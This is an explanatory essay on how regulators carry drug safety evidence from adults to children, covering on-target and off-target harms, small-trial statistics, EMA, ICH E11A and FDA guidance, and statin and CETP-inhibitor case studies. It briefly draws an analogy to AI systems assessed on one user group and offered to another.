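# Carrying safety evidence from one population to another: on-target drug harms and harms from an AI system's intended capabilities

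## Drug targets, side effects and the shortage of safety data in children

Drug companies usually test a new medicine in adults first. When a company later wants to sell it for children, the regulator has to judge its safety with plenty of evidence from adults but relatively little from children. The regulator could require large new trials in children, but these would add years of delay and enrol many more children in research. It could also use what regulators call paediatric extrapolation, which means assessing how much of the adult evidence holds for children and reducing the amount of new data required accordingly.

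A drug's safety in adults is often, but not always, a good guide to its safety in children. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012) examined a sample of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of medicines tested in children. Most of the reviews that compared children with adults found similar safety profiles. But adolescents taking aripiprazole for schizophrenia had sleepiness and movement problems more often than adults did, and children taking the arthritis drug adalimumab, unlike adults, had raised levels of a muscle enzyme.

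It is hard to tell from a list of adult side effects which ones will look the same in children. One idea is to ask how the drug causes each side effect, and to trust the adult evidence most when the cause is the same action that makes the drug work.

### From dose to response

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, called the drug's target, and changing what it does. According to *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018), the target is usually a protein: a receptor, which passes on a signal when the right substance binds to it; an enzyme, which speeds up a chemical reaction; or a channel, which lets charged particles through a cell's membrane. A few drugs have no such target and instead replace something the body lacks, such as iron. For some drugs that clearly work, pharmacologists have not settled what the target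 is. Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, inhibits an enzyme that Aronson and colleagues call only a strong candidate for its target.

The dose is what the patient takes. Exposure is how much of the drug reaches the body and for how long, and pharmacologists estimate it by measuring the drug's concentration in blood, either at a chosen moment or over a stretch of time. If they plot concentration against time after a dose, the area under the curve gives the total exposure. For many drugs a simple relation holds:

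total exposure = amount absorbed ÷ clearance

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body rids of a drug in an hour. Someone who absorbs 100 milligrams and clears 10 litres an hour has an exposure of 10 milligram-hours per litre. Someone who clears 5 litres an hour has an exposure of 20 from the same absorbed dose. Age affects clearance because the liver and kidneys, which do most of the clearing, mature during childhood. Body size and other medicines also affect it.

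Even among adults, a dosing rule that works in a trial can fail outside it. Doctors commonly dose enoxaparin, an injected drug against blood clots, by body weight. Aronson and colleagues point out that lean body weight predicts how quickly the body clears the drug better than total weight does. The difference hardly matters in the fairly lean patients who tend to enter trials, but a dose based on total weight can expose an obese patient to toxic levels of the drug.

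Response is what the drug does, good or bad, at a given exposure. The usual picture is a curve that plots the size or frequency of an effect against exposure. Benefit and harm have separate curves, and a good dose puts most patients high on the benefit curve and low on the harm curve. A dose can produce a different exposure in a child than in an adult, and a child can also respond differently at the same exposure. According to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024), which regulators agreed internationally, the response may differ because the body makes more or less of the target at different ages, or because the target is more or less sensitive. In the extreme case, a drug that acts only on one receptor should do nothing in infants who do not yet have that receptor.

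### On-target and off-target harms

Warfarin prevents blood clots by blocking an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which the liver needs to make several clotting proteins. Too little warfarin may leave the patient with a dangerous clot, and too much may cause bleeding. The bleeding is an excess of the drug's intended effect, so Aronson and colleagues class it as on-target, and doctors can manage it by lowering the dose.

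Terfenadine, by contrast, caused an off-target harm, one unrelated to how the drug relieves hay fever. It went on sale in 1985 and was, according to the FDA, the first prescription antihistamine to relieve hay fever without making people drowsy. Its target is a receptor for histamine, a substance the body releases in an allergic reaction, but it also blocks hERG, a potassium channel in heart muscle. Potassium flowing out through this channel helps to reset each heart cell electrically after a beat. When a drug blocks the channel, the reset takes longer, and the heart can fall into an abnormal and occasionally fatal rhythm.

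The terfenadine case also shows why exposure and dose need separate names. The FDA received reports of serious and sometimes fatal heart rhythm disturbances in patients who had liver disease or were also taking certain other medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin. The drug had built up in their blood, so their exposure had risen although the dose had not changed. Mallillin, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Body Weight*, trace the danger to inhibition of CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks terfenadine down.

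The body converts terfenadine into fexofenadine, which provides nearly all of the benefit. A later review, *Fexofenadine*, describes studies in healthy adults in which single doses of up to 800 milligrams had a cardiac safety profile similar to that of a placebo. The FDA approved fexofenadine in July 1996 and then determined that terfenadine should leave the market. Fexofenadine keeps the benefit without the harm, which is good evidence that terfenadine caused the two through different molecules. Warfarin's benefit and its bleeding can't be separated in this way, because both come from the same effect on clotting and differ only in the size of that effect.

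Broadly defined, an on-target harm is an adverse effect that a drug produces by acting on its intended target, whether in the intended tissue or in another one. An off-target harm comes from the drug's action on some other molecule, or by a route unrelated to the target. Drugs that treat an overactive bladder by blocking a receptor in the bladder wall often cause a dry mouth, because the salivary glands carry the same receptor. Gamalo, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Extent of Safety Database in Pediatric Drug Development*, count such effects in other tissues as on-target. Aronson and colleagues use the term only for an exaggerated version of the therapeutic effect, so whether a harm counts as on-target can depend on the definition used.

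### Why trials in children are small

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics of pediatric interventional drug trials registered between 2015 and 2024*, examined 2,928 drug trials open only to children on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main public register. About two thirds (67.5%) had 100 participants or fewer, and 89% had no more than 300. Only 49 trials had more than 1,000. About half of the Phase 3 trials, the late-stage ones meant to confirm that a treatment works, also had 100 participants or fewer, so early, exploratory studies alone don't explain the small sizes.

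For comparison, an older international guideline, ICH E1, sets a general benchmark for drugs taken long term. The version that the European Medicines Agency publishes suggests that 300 to 600 patients are usually enough to observe delayed harms that affect 0.5% to 5% of people, and it recommends treating 100 patients for at least a year. Gamalo and colleagues note that some of the guideline's recommendations may not be feasible in children.

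Safety data in children are scarce partly because fewer children than adults have most of the diseases for which companies develop drugs. Sick children cannot consent for themselves, so researchers need their parents' permission, and experts interviewed for *Pediatric Market Access* described the burden this puts on families. *Personalized Neonatal Therapy*, a review about newborns, also points to high development costs and a small, fragmented market. Children also range from premature babies to seventeen-year-olds, so a trial that spreads 100 participants across that range has very few at any one age.

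A less obvious reason for the shortage is how researchers choose the size of a trial. They normally base it on how many participants they need to show that the drug is effective. Gamalo and colleagues observe that no comparably clear benchmark exists for safety, where there are many possible harms and no single one to plan around. If a regulator accepts adult evidence that the drug works, researchers lose the main reason to run a large paediatric trial, and most of the safety data it would have produced are never collected.

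In 2021, the FDA extended its approval of the epilepsy drug brivaracetam to children as young as one month. According to Gamalo and colleagues, the paediatric safety data came from three studies, two with a combined 346 participants and one with 50. None of the studies had a comparison group, which makes it harder to tell a side effect from an illness the child would have had anyway.

The shortage of safety data in children can persist for years, even when American law requires companies to study a drug in children. Gamalo and colleagues cite an analysis of these required studies, which found that companies had completed only about a third of them after a median follow-up of 6.8 years.

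### What a small trial can miss

Suppose that 100 children take a drug and none of them has a seizure. It would be a mistake to conclude that the drug never causes seizures, but the result does put a limit on how common they are likely to be. Statisticians calculate the limit as follows. If each child has the same risk *p*, and one child's outcome does not affect another's, the chance that all *n* children escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

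(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small risk, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if no events occur among *n* people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*. With 100 children the limit is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%. A harm that affects one child in fifty could therefore fail to appear among 100 children. If 100,000 children later took the drug, about 2,000 would be harmed.

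The same arithmetic gives the chance that a trial will turn up even one case of a harm with a known frequency.

| Children treated | Upper limit if no cases occur | Chance of at least one case if the true risk is 1 in 100 | Chance of at least one case if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 99% | 95% |

A trial of 300 treated children will probably reveal a harm that affects one in a hundred but miss one that affects one in a thousand. A single case may also be mistaken for coincidence, particularly if the condition sometimes occurs in untreated children.

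In this rule, *n* must be the number of children who received the drug, so the limit is often higher than total enrolment suggests. In a trial of 100 children that gives half of them a placebo, *n* is 50 and the limit rises to about 6%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 60 of the 300 treated children are infants and none of those infants has the harm, the trial rules out only risks above about 5% for infants.

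A count of zero also means little if the study was unlikely to detect the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, advises readers to check how thoroughly the study looked for harms and how long it observed patients. A twelve-week trial cannot reveal a harm that takes five years to develop, however many patients it includes. Duration is a particular worry with children. The Institute of Medicine committee identified possible harms to growth and the nervous system that would not have shown up in the studies it examined, and it noted that a child with asthma or diabetes may take a medicine for decades based on short trials.

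### Carrying evidence from one group to another

The source population is the group in which researchers gathered the safety evidence, and the new population is the group to which a regulator hopes to apply it. Regulators call these the "reference population" and the "target population", where "target" does not mean the molecule a drug acts on. The source population is often adults, but it can be older children when the new population is younger children.

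Extrapolation means using evidence from the source population to reduce the evidence needed in the new one. Depending on how much can be extrapolated, a regulator might still want a full trial in children or might accept a study that finds the dose that gives them the exposure seen in adults. Regulators have long been more willing to extrapolate a drug's benefits than its harms, although the European Medicines Agency now allows both.

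Borrowing is the statistical form of extrapolation, in which data from the source population are given a chosen weight in the estimate for the new population. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 2,000 treated adults (2%) had a certain harm, and none of 100 treated children did. An analyst who counts each adult as a tenth of a child adds the equivalent of 200 children with 4 cases, so the combined estimate is 4 in 300, or 1.3%. With full weight on the adults it would be 1.9%, and with none it would be zero. The children's data are too sparse to show which weight is right, so the choice has to rest largely on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the drug causes the harm.

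AI developers face a similar question when they have assessed a system with one group of users, such as working adults, and want to offer it to another, such as teenagers. They have to decide how much of the first assessment still holds. It might help them to know whether a given harm arises when the system works as they intended or from a fault.

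## What regulators allow and who proposed the on-target rule

Gamalo and colleagues, whose lead author worked at the drug company Pfizer, proposed the rule that adult safety data carry over to children whenever a harm is on-target. Neither the European nor the American drug regulator has such a rule. European guidance from 2018 comes close to it in one sentence, and the international guideline ICH E11A lets companies extrapolate safety under certain conditions.

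It is easy to overstate what regulators accept. CenterWatch's *Pediatric Extrapolation OK to Evaluate Safety, ICH Draft Guideline Says*, a trade news report on the 2022 draft of ICH E11A, opens by stating that adult trial data can be used to evaluate a drug's safety in children. That sentence mentions no conditions, although most of what regulators have written on the subject is about the conditions.

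### The European position in 2018

The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Reflection paper on the use of extrapolation in the development of medicines* (2018) deals mainly with efficacy, meaning how well a drug works. Its key passage on safety ends a list of factors that could limit extrapolation. EMA accepts that safety information from a source population may predict short-term risks related to the drug's mode of action and dose. But it says that nobody can extrapolate long-term risks to growth and maturation from adults, so companies need new data from children to look for unexpected, age-specific harms. EMA concludes that relying on extrapolation alone "will not usually be possible", certainly for drugs that children take for a long time.

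A risk that comes from a drug's mode of action is roughly an on-target harm, and the mention of dose narrows the description. Bleeding from warfarin fits both parts. Terfenadine's effect on the heart fits only the part about dose, because it depended on exposure but not on the drug's intended action.

EMA's examples of source populations are children with a different disease and patients taking other drugs with the same mode of action. They do not include adults taking the same drug, although EMA counts adults as a possible source population elsewhere in the paper. Gamalo and colleagues, citing the 2017 draft, read the European position as allowing companies to extrapolate short-term safety data from adults to children. The wording permits that reading, but the examples suggest that EMA had more cautious uses in mind.

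A worked example on HIV shows how cautious EMA is. EMA assumes that the same exposure to a drug has the same effect on HIV at any age, so a company can choose doses that give children the same blood levels as adults and rely on the adult trials for efficacy. This is about as favourable a case for extrapolation as there is, yet EMA states that "safety would not be extrapolated". The adult data help decide what the paediatric trials should look for, and EMA decides case by case whether children need long-term follow-up.

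For Gaucher disease, an inherited disorder that damages several organs, the EMA would consider using evidence from adults for a drug's efficacy in the liver, blood and lungs, but not in the nervous system. It still wants studies in children to look for age-specific harms.

Long-term developmental harms are excluded because adults have stopped growing, so a trial in adults can't show that a drug slows growth, however many people take part. EMA also points to effects on the nervous system and on sexual maturation, which may become visible only in adolescence or adulthood. It advises companies to measure children's growth and organ function at the start of treatment and to keep measuring them after the drug goes on sale.

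### What ICH E11A changed

Regulators and industry associations agree common technical guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its regulatory members adopted the E11A guideline in August 2024, and the European Medicines Agency brought it into effect in January 2025. In it, regulators acknowledge that they used to consider extrapolating safety generally unacceptable, and explain that their understanding has since changed.

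Regulators now reason about safety as they already did about efficacy. A company reviews what it knows about the drug's harms in the source population, works out what remains uncertain in children, and designs its paediatric studies to fill those gaps. It uses the adult data to help decide which new data to collect and how much.

Regulators used to treat the similarity of a disease in adults and children as a yes-or-no question. E11A replaces this with a continuum and avoids the labels "full", "partial" and "no" extrapolation. A company might run a full randomised trial in children at one end of the continuum, and might not need to collect any new data at the other, where the existing clinical evidence is robust.

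A company that wants to extrapolate safety from adults to children has to answer a list of questions. Some are about the evidence, such as how much safety data the adult studies provide, how good the data are, and what animal or laboratory studies add. Others are about the treatment, such as whether children will take the drug for longer than adults did or need a higher exposure, and whether the exposure that produces the benefit also predicts a particular toxicity. The company also has to consider whether children will be taking another medicine that makes a side effect worse, and whether the product tested in adults contains different inactive ingredients.

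Only one of the questions mentions the distinction between on-target and off-target effects. It asks whether the drug has known effects of either kind that matter for children's safety. The distinction comes up again where regulators list situations in which a company should consider collecting more paediatric safety data:

- The drug is a new molecule in a new class.
- It has "known on- or off-target age-related safety concerns".
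- Studies in the source population found a significant harm that would be especially important in children.
- The drug has a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that the dose that helps is close to the dose that harms.

So E11A does not rank on-target harms above off-target ones as candidates for extrapolation. A known age-related concern of either kind is a reason to collect more data. The last item also counts against extrapolating some textbook on-target harms, such as bleeding from warfarin.

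The same difficulty arises with the guideline's example of an age-specific harm, which is that corticosteroids can slow growth in children who have not reached puberty. The drugs probably do this largely through the same receptor they act on to reduce inflammation, so the harm is on-target under the broad definition, but adult trials still cannot reveal it.

E11A allows much smaller safety studies than regulators once expected. In some circumstances, a company needs no safety data beyond what it has already collected from children while extrapolating efficacy. Regulators discourage arbitrary sizes for the safety database and ask for a clinical justification, but they give no formula for calculating the size.

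### Building the safety database around on-target effects

Gamalo and colleagues suggested one possible justification while E11A was still a draft, in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. They complain that regulators often require a certain number of children "without sufficient scientific rationale", and that the resulting database may still be too small to show whether the drug's safety differs in children.

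They propose that a company should base the size of the database on the drug's known on-target effects. The company would estimate how often these effects occur in children and judge whether the rates are likely to be similar to those in adults. A higher rate in children would matter if it changed the balance of benefit and risk. Their example is a rate more than three times that in adults.

Gamalo and colleagues argue partly that on-target harms are predictable because they follow from what the target does in the body. A company can begin anticipating them when it chooses the target, long before it tests the drug in children. Gamalo and colleagues add that these harms tend to be mild and can resolve with a lower dose, and they cite an estimate that on-target effects make up about 80% of observed adverse events. Off-target harms are usually rarer and harder to predict, and a small trial would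 estimate their frequency poorly anyway.

They also argue that on-target effects are easier to measure well. The rates of these effects generally come from controlled trials, which let researchers separate the drug's effect from illness that would have occurred anyway. If the same mechanism produces the effect in adults and children, statisticians can use the adult data to make the paediatric estimate more precise. Unless something like this reduces the amount of new safety data needed, a large safety requirement can cancel out what a company and its trial participants gain when a regulator accepts adult evidence of efficacy.

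The 80% figure is weaker support than it looks. It comes from a scheme that separates exaggerated versions of a drug's normal effects from "bizarre" reactions with no clear relation to dose, and Gamalo and colleagues treat these groups as roughly on-target and off-target. Terfenadine does not fit the scheme well, since its effect on the heart was off-target but depended on exposure. The figure is also a share of all adverse events, so it is little guide to how severe they are. If on-target harms do tend to be mild, a database designed around them would focus on the less important harms.

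A bigger problem is that Gamalo and colleagues write in their discussion that "on-target effects will be similar between adults and children" without comparing the rates of on-target harms in the two groups. Elsewhere they are more cautious and propose using the database to help determine whether the effects are similar. They also acknowledge that growth and development can cause unexpected harms or change the response to a dose. Assuming similarity would justify the largest savings, because a company that has to test for it needs enough children to detect a difference, whereas one that can assume it needs far fewer.

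Gamalo's employer, like other drug companies, would benefit from smaller paediatric trials. The paper includes a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily their employers'. The commercial interest is a reason to want data behind the assumption of similarity, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Under the proposal, companies must still assess other kinds of adverse event, and Gamalo and colleagues give equal importance to harms to development. Depending on the drug and the children's ages, researchers might track growth, reproductive development or cognition. The on-target effects would determine how many children a study enrolls but wouldn't limit what researchers record.

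The number of children treated, though, limits what researchers can find. A hundred children may be enough to study a common on-target effect, but will probably not be enough to reveal a harm that affects one in a thousand, even with careful monitoring.

### What experience with similar drugs adds

Gamalo and colleagues apply their idea more to some drugs than to others. They divide development programmes into three "archetypes" according to what is already known about the drug's class when the company plans its paediatric studies.

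| Archetype | Approved drugs in the same class | Example | Likely studies in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Finerenone for type 2 diabetes | A robust efficacy trial and possibly a large safety database |
| B | For adults only | Rimegepant for migraine | Much the same as for A |
| C | For adults and children | Brivaracetam for partial-onset seizures | A study of dosing and a study of safety |

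They see the best opportunity for extrapolating on-target effects in archetype C, where the mechanism's effects in children are already known from other drugs in the class. Their main example is brivaracetam, which is chemically related to an older epilepsy drug, levetiracetam. The FDA approved levetiracetam for children aged 4 to 16 in 2005, supported by a placebo-controlled trial in 198 participants. In 2011 it extended the approval to children as young as one month, drawing on four studies that included a placebo-controlled trial with 116 participants and two long-term safety studies with 255 and 223.

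When brivaracetam followed in 2021, its three uncontrolled studies together had more participants than either placebo-controlled trial of levetiracetam, so the clearest reduction in testing was the lack of a comparison group.

The example also supports a narrower conclusion than the on-target rule. Many of the children in the earlier trials had taken a closely related drug for the same disease. Doctors could draw on their experience as well as that of adults who had taken brivaracetam itself. EMA had suggested similar sources in 2018: other groups of children and other drugs with the same mode of action.

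A drug in archetype C can still need a large programme. Gamalo and colleagues put the migraine drug lasmiditan in this archetype, but its paediatric programme was about as large as rimegepant's because researchers had not yet established that adult results for migraine drugs hold in children. The multiple sclerosis drug ofatumumab also had a safety database of the traditional size, even though the case for extrapolation had already been made. The paediatric plan agreed with EMA for eslicarbazepine, an epilepsy drug related to two older ones, included eight trials.

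### The American position

In 2022, Gamalo and colleagues reported that Europe and the United States differed on extrapolating safety. In the United States, they wrote, the understanding was that companies could not do it, because a drug's adverse effects can differ between children and adults. They cited a 1994 FDA rule on drug labelling.

*Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval*, a review of trials in childhood rheumatic disease, describes the approach that the FDA first proposed that year. If the disease and the response to treatment were similar enough in children and adults, a company could rely on adult trials to show efficacy. It still had to supply dosing and safety data from children, but these could come from relatively small open-label studies, in which everyone knows which treatment the children receive.

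On 30 December 2024, the FDA announced that it had adopted the international guideline, in *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation; International Council for Harmonisation; Guidance for Industry; Availability* (2024). The notice highlights safety extrapolation and the idea of a continuum. The guidance does not bind the FDA or the public, so companies may use another approach that satisfies the law, and the FDA has not committed to accepting any particular extrapolation.

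A year later, the FDA held a workshop on what the new approach leaves unresolved. In its announcement, *Pediatric Developmental Safety Assessment* (2025), the agency accepts that companies can extrapolate safety from adults "under some conditions". It adds that researchers cannot use adults to evaluate toxicity to a developing body, so they need other methods. Researchers have long relied on tests in young animals, but the FDA says these have limitations and wants alternatives. Clinical pharmacologists at the agency have also published a commentary on the problem, *Paediatric developmental safety and the ICH E11A extrapolation of safety*.

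Much of the workshop concerned off-target effects. Its agenda, *Pediatric Developmental Safety Assessment and New Approach Methodologies* (2025), has a session on "secondary targets", the molecules a drug acts on besides its intended one. One talk was about choosing a standard panel of these molecules to test for risks to children's development, and another was about a tool that flags off-target interactions of particular concern in children.

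This focus gives the on-target idea some indirect support, because it suggests that FDA scientists regard off-target effects in children as a serious gap in what adult data can show. But the same session began with a project studying gene activity in children's tissues at different stages of development. Such a project could also reveal that a drug's intended target is more abundant in children or has a different function, in which case the on-target harms might differ too.

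### Safety extrapolation in recent use

Regulators have approved some paediatric uses with very little new evidence from children. According to *Advancing Pediatric Dose Scaling*, they approved adalimumab for adolescents with hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, without any paediatric trial in that disease. The disease was too rare in adolescents for a trial, so the approval rested mainly on modelling. But some paediatric safety data existed because children with arthritis had already taken adalimumab.

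*Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval* reports that the FDA has given similar advice on juvenile psoriatic arthritis. A company can support use in these patients with adult trials and data from children who have psoriasis or a related form of arthritis, without a separate study of drug levels. These cases show how much a regulator will accept when other children have taken the same drug, but they are weaker evidence that adult safety data alone can suffice.

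Some specialists want to go further. *Novel Agents on the Therapeutic Horizon For Paediatric Inflammatory Bowel Diseases* describes a framework by Turner and colleagues that would extrapolate both efficacy and safety from adults or adolescents to children aged 2 to 12, after at least one study to establish the dose. Like EMA in 2018, they separate short-term from long-term safety. Evidence on short-term safety could come from adults, but large registries would follow children for long-term harms after approval. The framework excludes children whose disease begins before the age of two, because disease that starts that early has different causes.

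*Expedited research and approval of medicines for drug-resistant bacterial infections in children* makes a comparable case for antibiotics. It describes extrapolating safety data as a key principle for more efficient paediatric development, particularly in well-studied drug classes. Small trials with four to six children in each age group could supplement the adult evidence, and studies after approval could look for further harms. Six children can help to establish a dose, but nearly all the reassurance about side effects would have to come from other evidence. If none of the six has a particular harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is still about 39%.

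The on-target rule cannot justify extrapolating safety evidence for antibiotics from one population to another. An antibiotic's intended target is in the bacterium, so most of its harms to the patient are off-target, except those that come from killing useful bacteria. The case for extrapolation relies on long experience with the class and on similar exposure to the drug in both populations. That case is weaker for newborns, whose immature blood–brain barrier may let more of a drug into the brain.

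## Showing that a harm is on-target

A side effect alone is not enough to identify the molecule through which a drug caused it, so a company needs more evidence to call the harm on-target. After researchers found side effects from two kinds of cholesterol drug, they had to work out whether the intended targets were responsible. Statins block HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol, and they slightly raise the risk of type 2 diabetes. Torcetrapib blocked cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), which moves fats between the particles that carry cholesterol in the blood, and it raised blood pressure.

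According to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, a review of these drugs, torcetrapib's main trial enrolled 15,067 patients and ended early, in December 2006, because deaths and cardiovascular events were more common among those taking the drug. Companies were already developing other drugs against the same target, cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), so it was urgent to learn whether torcetrapib's harms were on-target. *Separating the Mechanism-Based and Off-Target Actions of Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors* (Sofat, Hingorani and colleagues, 2009) describes the dilemma. A large trial of another CETP inhibitor would settle whether it also raised blood pressure, as torcetrapib had, but it might put the participants in the same danger. Abandoning the whole class might deprive patients of a valuable treatment.

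### Dose, and drugs that share a target

Researchers usually start by comparing doses. *Effects of statin therapy on diagnoses of new-onset diabetes and worsening glycaemia* (Reith, Preiss and colleagues, 2024) pooled individual participants' records from large blinded trials. Compared with a placebo, low- or moderate-intensity statin treatment raised the rate of new diabetes by 10%, and high-intensity treatment raised it by 36%.

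If a harm becomes more common as the dose rises, the drug is probably causing it, but it could be acting through any molecule, not just its target. Terfenadine's effect on the heart, for example, depended on exposure but was off-target. Comparing the doses at which the benefit and the harm level off is more informative. Once a drug has blocked nearly all of its target, a higher dose can add little benefit, so a harm that keeps growing probably comes from the drug's action on a different molecule.

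Researchers can also check whether other drugs with the same target cause the same harm. Two drugs with very different chemical structures are unlikely to bind to the same unintended molecules, so a harm they share probably comes from the target. Reith and colleagues found that the increase in diabetes was similar across statins. This is weaker evidence than a harm shared by very different drugs, because all statins contain a similar chemical group, the part that fits into HMG-CoA reductase, and it might also fit into other molecules.

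Two of the later CETP inhibitors, anacetrapib and evacetrapib, also raised blood pressure, though by less than torcetrapib did, although people often tell the torcetrapib story as if the later drugs had no such effect. Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues (2021) found this in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*, which combined 15 trials of four CETP inhibitors, with 79,961 participants. Dalcetrapib did not raise blood pressure, but it blocks CETP only weakly, so that result is poor evidence about the target.

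The trials still point to an off-target cause. Blocking CETP raises HDL cholesterol, so the rise in HDL is a rough measure of how thoroughly a drug blocks CETP. Anacetrapib and evacetrapib raised HDL by about 130%, compared with 52% for torcetrapib. If blocking CETP raised blood pressure, these two drugs should have raised it more than torcetrapib did, but they raised it less. They may share a weaker version of torcetrapib's off-target effect, since all three contain a chemical group that dalcetrapib lacks.

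A fifth CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, has a cleaner record so far, although the evidence comes from its manufacturer. *Pooled Safety Analysis of Hypertension Events in Phase III Trials of Obicetrapib* (2026) mentions no change in blood pressure in the early trials, and a company filing on CapEdge describes blood pressure results comparable to placebo in a later trial. The European Commission approved the drug in September 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *EC approves Menarini and NewAmsterdam’s obicetrapib therapies*.

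### Screening panels and animals without the target

Laboratories look for off-target actions directly by testing a drug against a panel of receptors, enzymes and channels. If the drug binds to one of them at concentrations that occur in patients, that binding may explain the harm. A negative result is less informative because, as Gamalo and colleagues note, the panels typically cover fewer than 100 molecules, while the body makes many thousands of different proteins.

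Even when researchers are confident that a harm is off-target, they may not know which molecule is responsible. Almost six years after the torcetrapib trial ended, *Clarifying off-target effects for torcetrapib using network pharmacology and reverse docking approach* (2012) described the detailed mechanisms of the drug's harms as still obscure. Researchers were then using computer models to search for proteins that the drug might bind to.

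Animal studies can help rule out a drug's target as the cause of a harm. Rats do not make CETP, yet torcetrapib raised their blood pressure too, according to the review *High-Density Lipoprotein*. Torcetrapib must therefore be able to raise blood pressure without acting on CETP, at least in rats. Sofat and colleagues add that anacetrapib did not raise blood pressure in animals.

For most targets, researchers have to breed animals that lack the gene for the target. If the drug does not cause the harm in these animals, the target is probably involved. This does not work when the animals need the target to survive. Mice that completely lack HMG-CoA reductase die as embryos, so researchers can only switch the gene off in particular tissues.

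### Inherited variants and the statin case

Some people inherit a gene variant that makes a drug's target slightly less active. Because parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random, carriers should not differ systematically from other people in diet, wealth or medical care. They resemble people who have taken a small dose of a perfectly selective drug since conception. If carriers have the harm more often than other people without taking the drug, the target's reduced activity is probably a cause. Researchers call this method Mendelian randomisation.

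Swerdlow, Preiss and colleagues (2015) applied this method to statins in *HMG-coenzyme A reductase inhibition, type 2 diabetes, and bodyweight*. They combined 43 genetic studies, with up to 223,463 participants, to examine two common variants in the gene for HMG-CoA reductase. Both variants lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins reduce. The researchers then compared the results with those of 20 statin trials, which included 129,170 participants without diabetes at the start. Over an average of 4.2 years, 3,858 people in the statin or higher-dose groups developed diabetes, compared with 3,481 in the comparison groups.

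| | One copy of the main variant | Statin treatment in trials |
|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol | 0.06 mmol/L lower | 0.92 mmol/L lower |
| Body weight | 0.30 kg higher | 0.24 kg higher |
| Odds of type 2 diabetes | 2% higher (95% confidence interval 0% to 5%) | 12% higher (6% to 18%) |

The main variant's link with diabetes was not statistically significant on its own. The second variant's link was clearer, with 6% higher odds of diabetes (3% to 9%). When Swerdlow and colleagues added data from another large genetic study, the increases came to 3% and 2%. These effects are small, but both they and the weight gain are in the same direction as the drugs' effects.

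The sizes of the effects match less closely. Statins lowered LDL cholesterol about 15 times as much as one copy of the variant did. If weight rose in proportion, people taking statins would have gained more than 4 kilograms, but they gained about a quarter of a kilogram. One possible reason is that the variant acts for a lifetime, while the trials lasted a few years. Such genetic evidence can therefore help to show that a harm is on-target, but it is a poor guide to how often the drug will cause it.

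This evidence also doesn't rule out other causes of the diabetes risk. *Glycaemic Effects of Non-statin Lipid-Lowering Therapies* lists several proposed off-target explanations, such as statins reducing calcium flow into the pancreatic cells that release insulin. Swerdlow and colleagues conclude only that blocking HMG-CoA reductase explains the risk "at least partially". The weight gain seemed too small to account for the extra diabetes, and intensive treatment led to more diabetes than moderate treatment but not more weight gain.

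Researchers also don't know how blocking the enzyme leads to diabetes. Low LDL cholesterol may be part of the cause. According to *PCSK9 genetic variants and risk of type 2 diabetes*, people who inherit very high LDL cholesterol are 50% less likely to have a diabetes diagnosis than their unaffected relatives. *Statins and risk of type 2 diabetes* describes a study of more than two million people that linked diabetes to gene variants that mimic ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug with a different target. But *Effects of ACLY Inhibition on Body Weight Distribution* presents genetic evidence that blocking another enzyme in cholesterol production, unlike blocking HMG-CoA reductase, would favourably affect where the body carries weight. If low LDL is the cause, the diabetes risk is on-target for statins but will also affect people who take other drugs that lower LDL.

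### The same test for torcetrapib

Sofat and colleagues used variants in the CETP gene to test whether blocking CETP raises blood pressure. In four trials with 17,911 participants, 60 milligrams of torcetrapib a day raised systolic blood pressure by 4.47 mmHg and HDL cholesterol by 0.78 mmol/L.

People with two copies of a CETP-lowering variant had HDL cholesterol 0.13 mmol/L higher than people with none. That is a sixth of torcetrapib's effect on HDL, so the variant was equivalent to about 10 milligrams of the drug. If blocking CETP caused the drug's rise in blood pressure, people with two copies should have about a sixth of that rise too. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Sofat and colleagues expected a difference of 0.72 mmHg. They observed a difference of 0.16 mmHg, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.60. Distinguishing such small differences took data from almost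 59,000 people.

Torcetrapib also raised the level of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt, and lowered potassium in the blood. Carriers of the variants had normal potassium levels. But the variants and the drug affected eight measures of blood fats in the same direction, so the variants seem to be a fair stand-in for blocking CETP.

The calculation assumes that blood pressure rises linearly with the dose. Sofat and colleagues could not check this, and they acknowledge that blood pressure might rise only once a drug has blocked enough CETP. The body might also adapt to a genetic variant during development in ways it can't adapt to a drug in middle age. But the genetic result agrees with the evidence from rats and the comparison between drugs, which have different weaknesses. Schmidt and colleagues later found that people with genetically lower CETP had, if anything, slightly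 lower blood pressure.

The same data predicted a harm that is probably on-target. Schmidt and colleagues found that genetically lower CETP was associated with a higher risk of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease (odds ratio 1.31). If they are right, any effective CETP inhibitor, including obicetrapib, could cause it.

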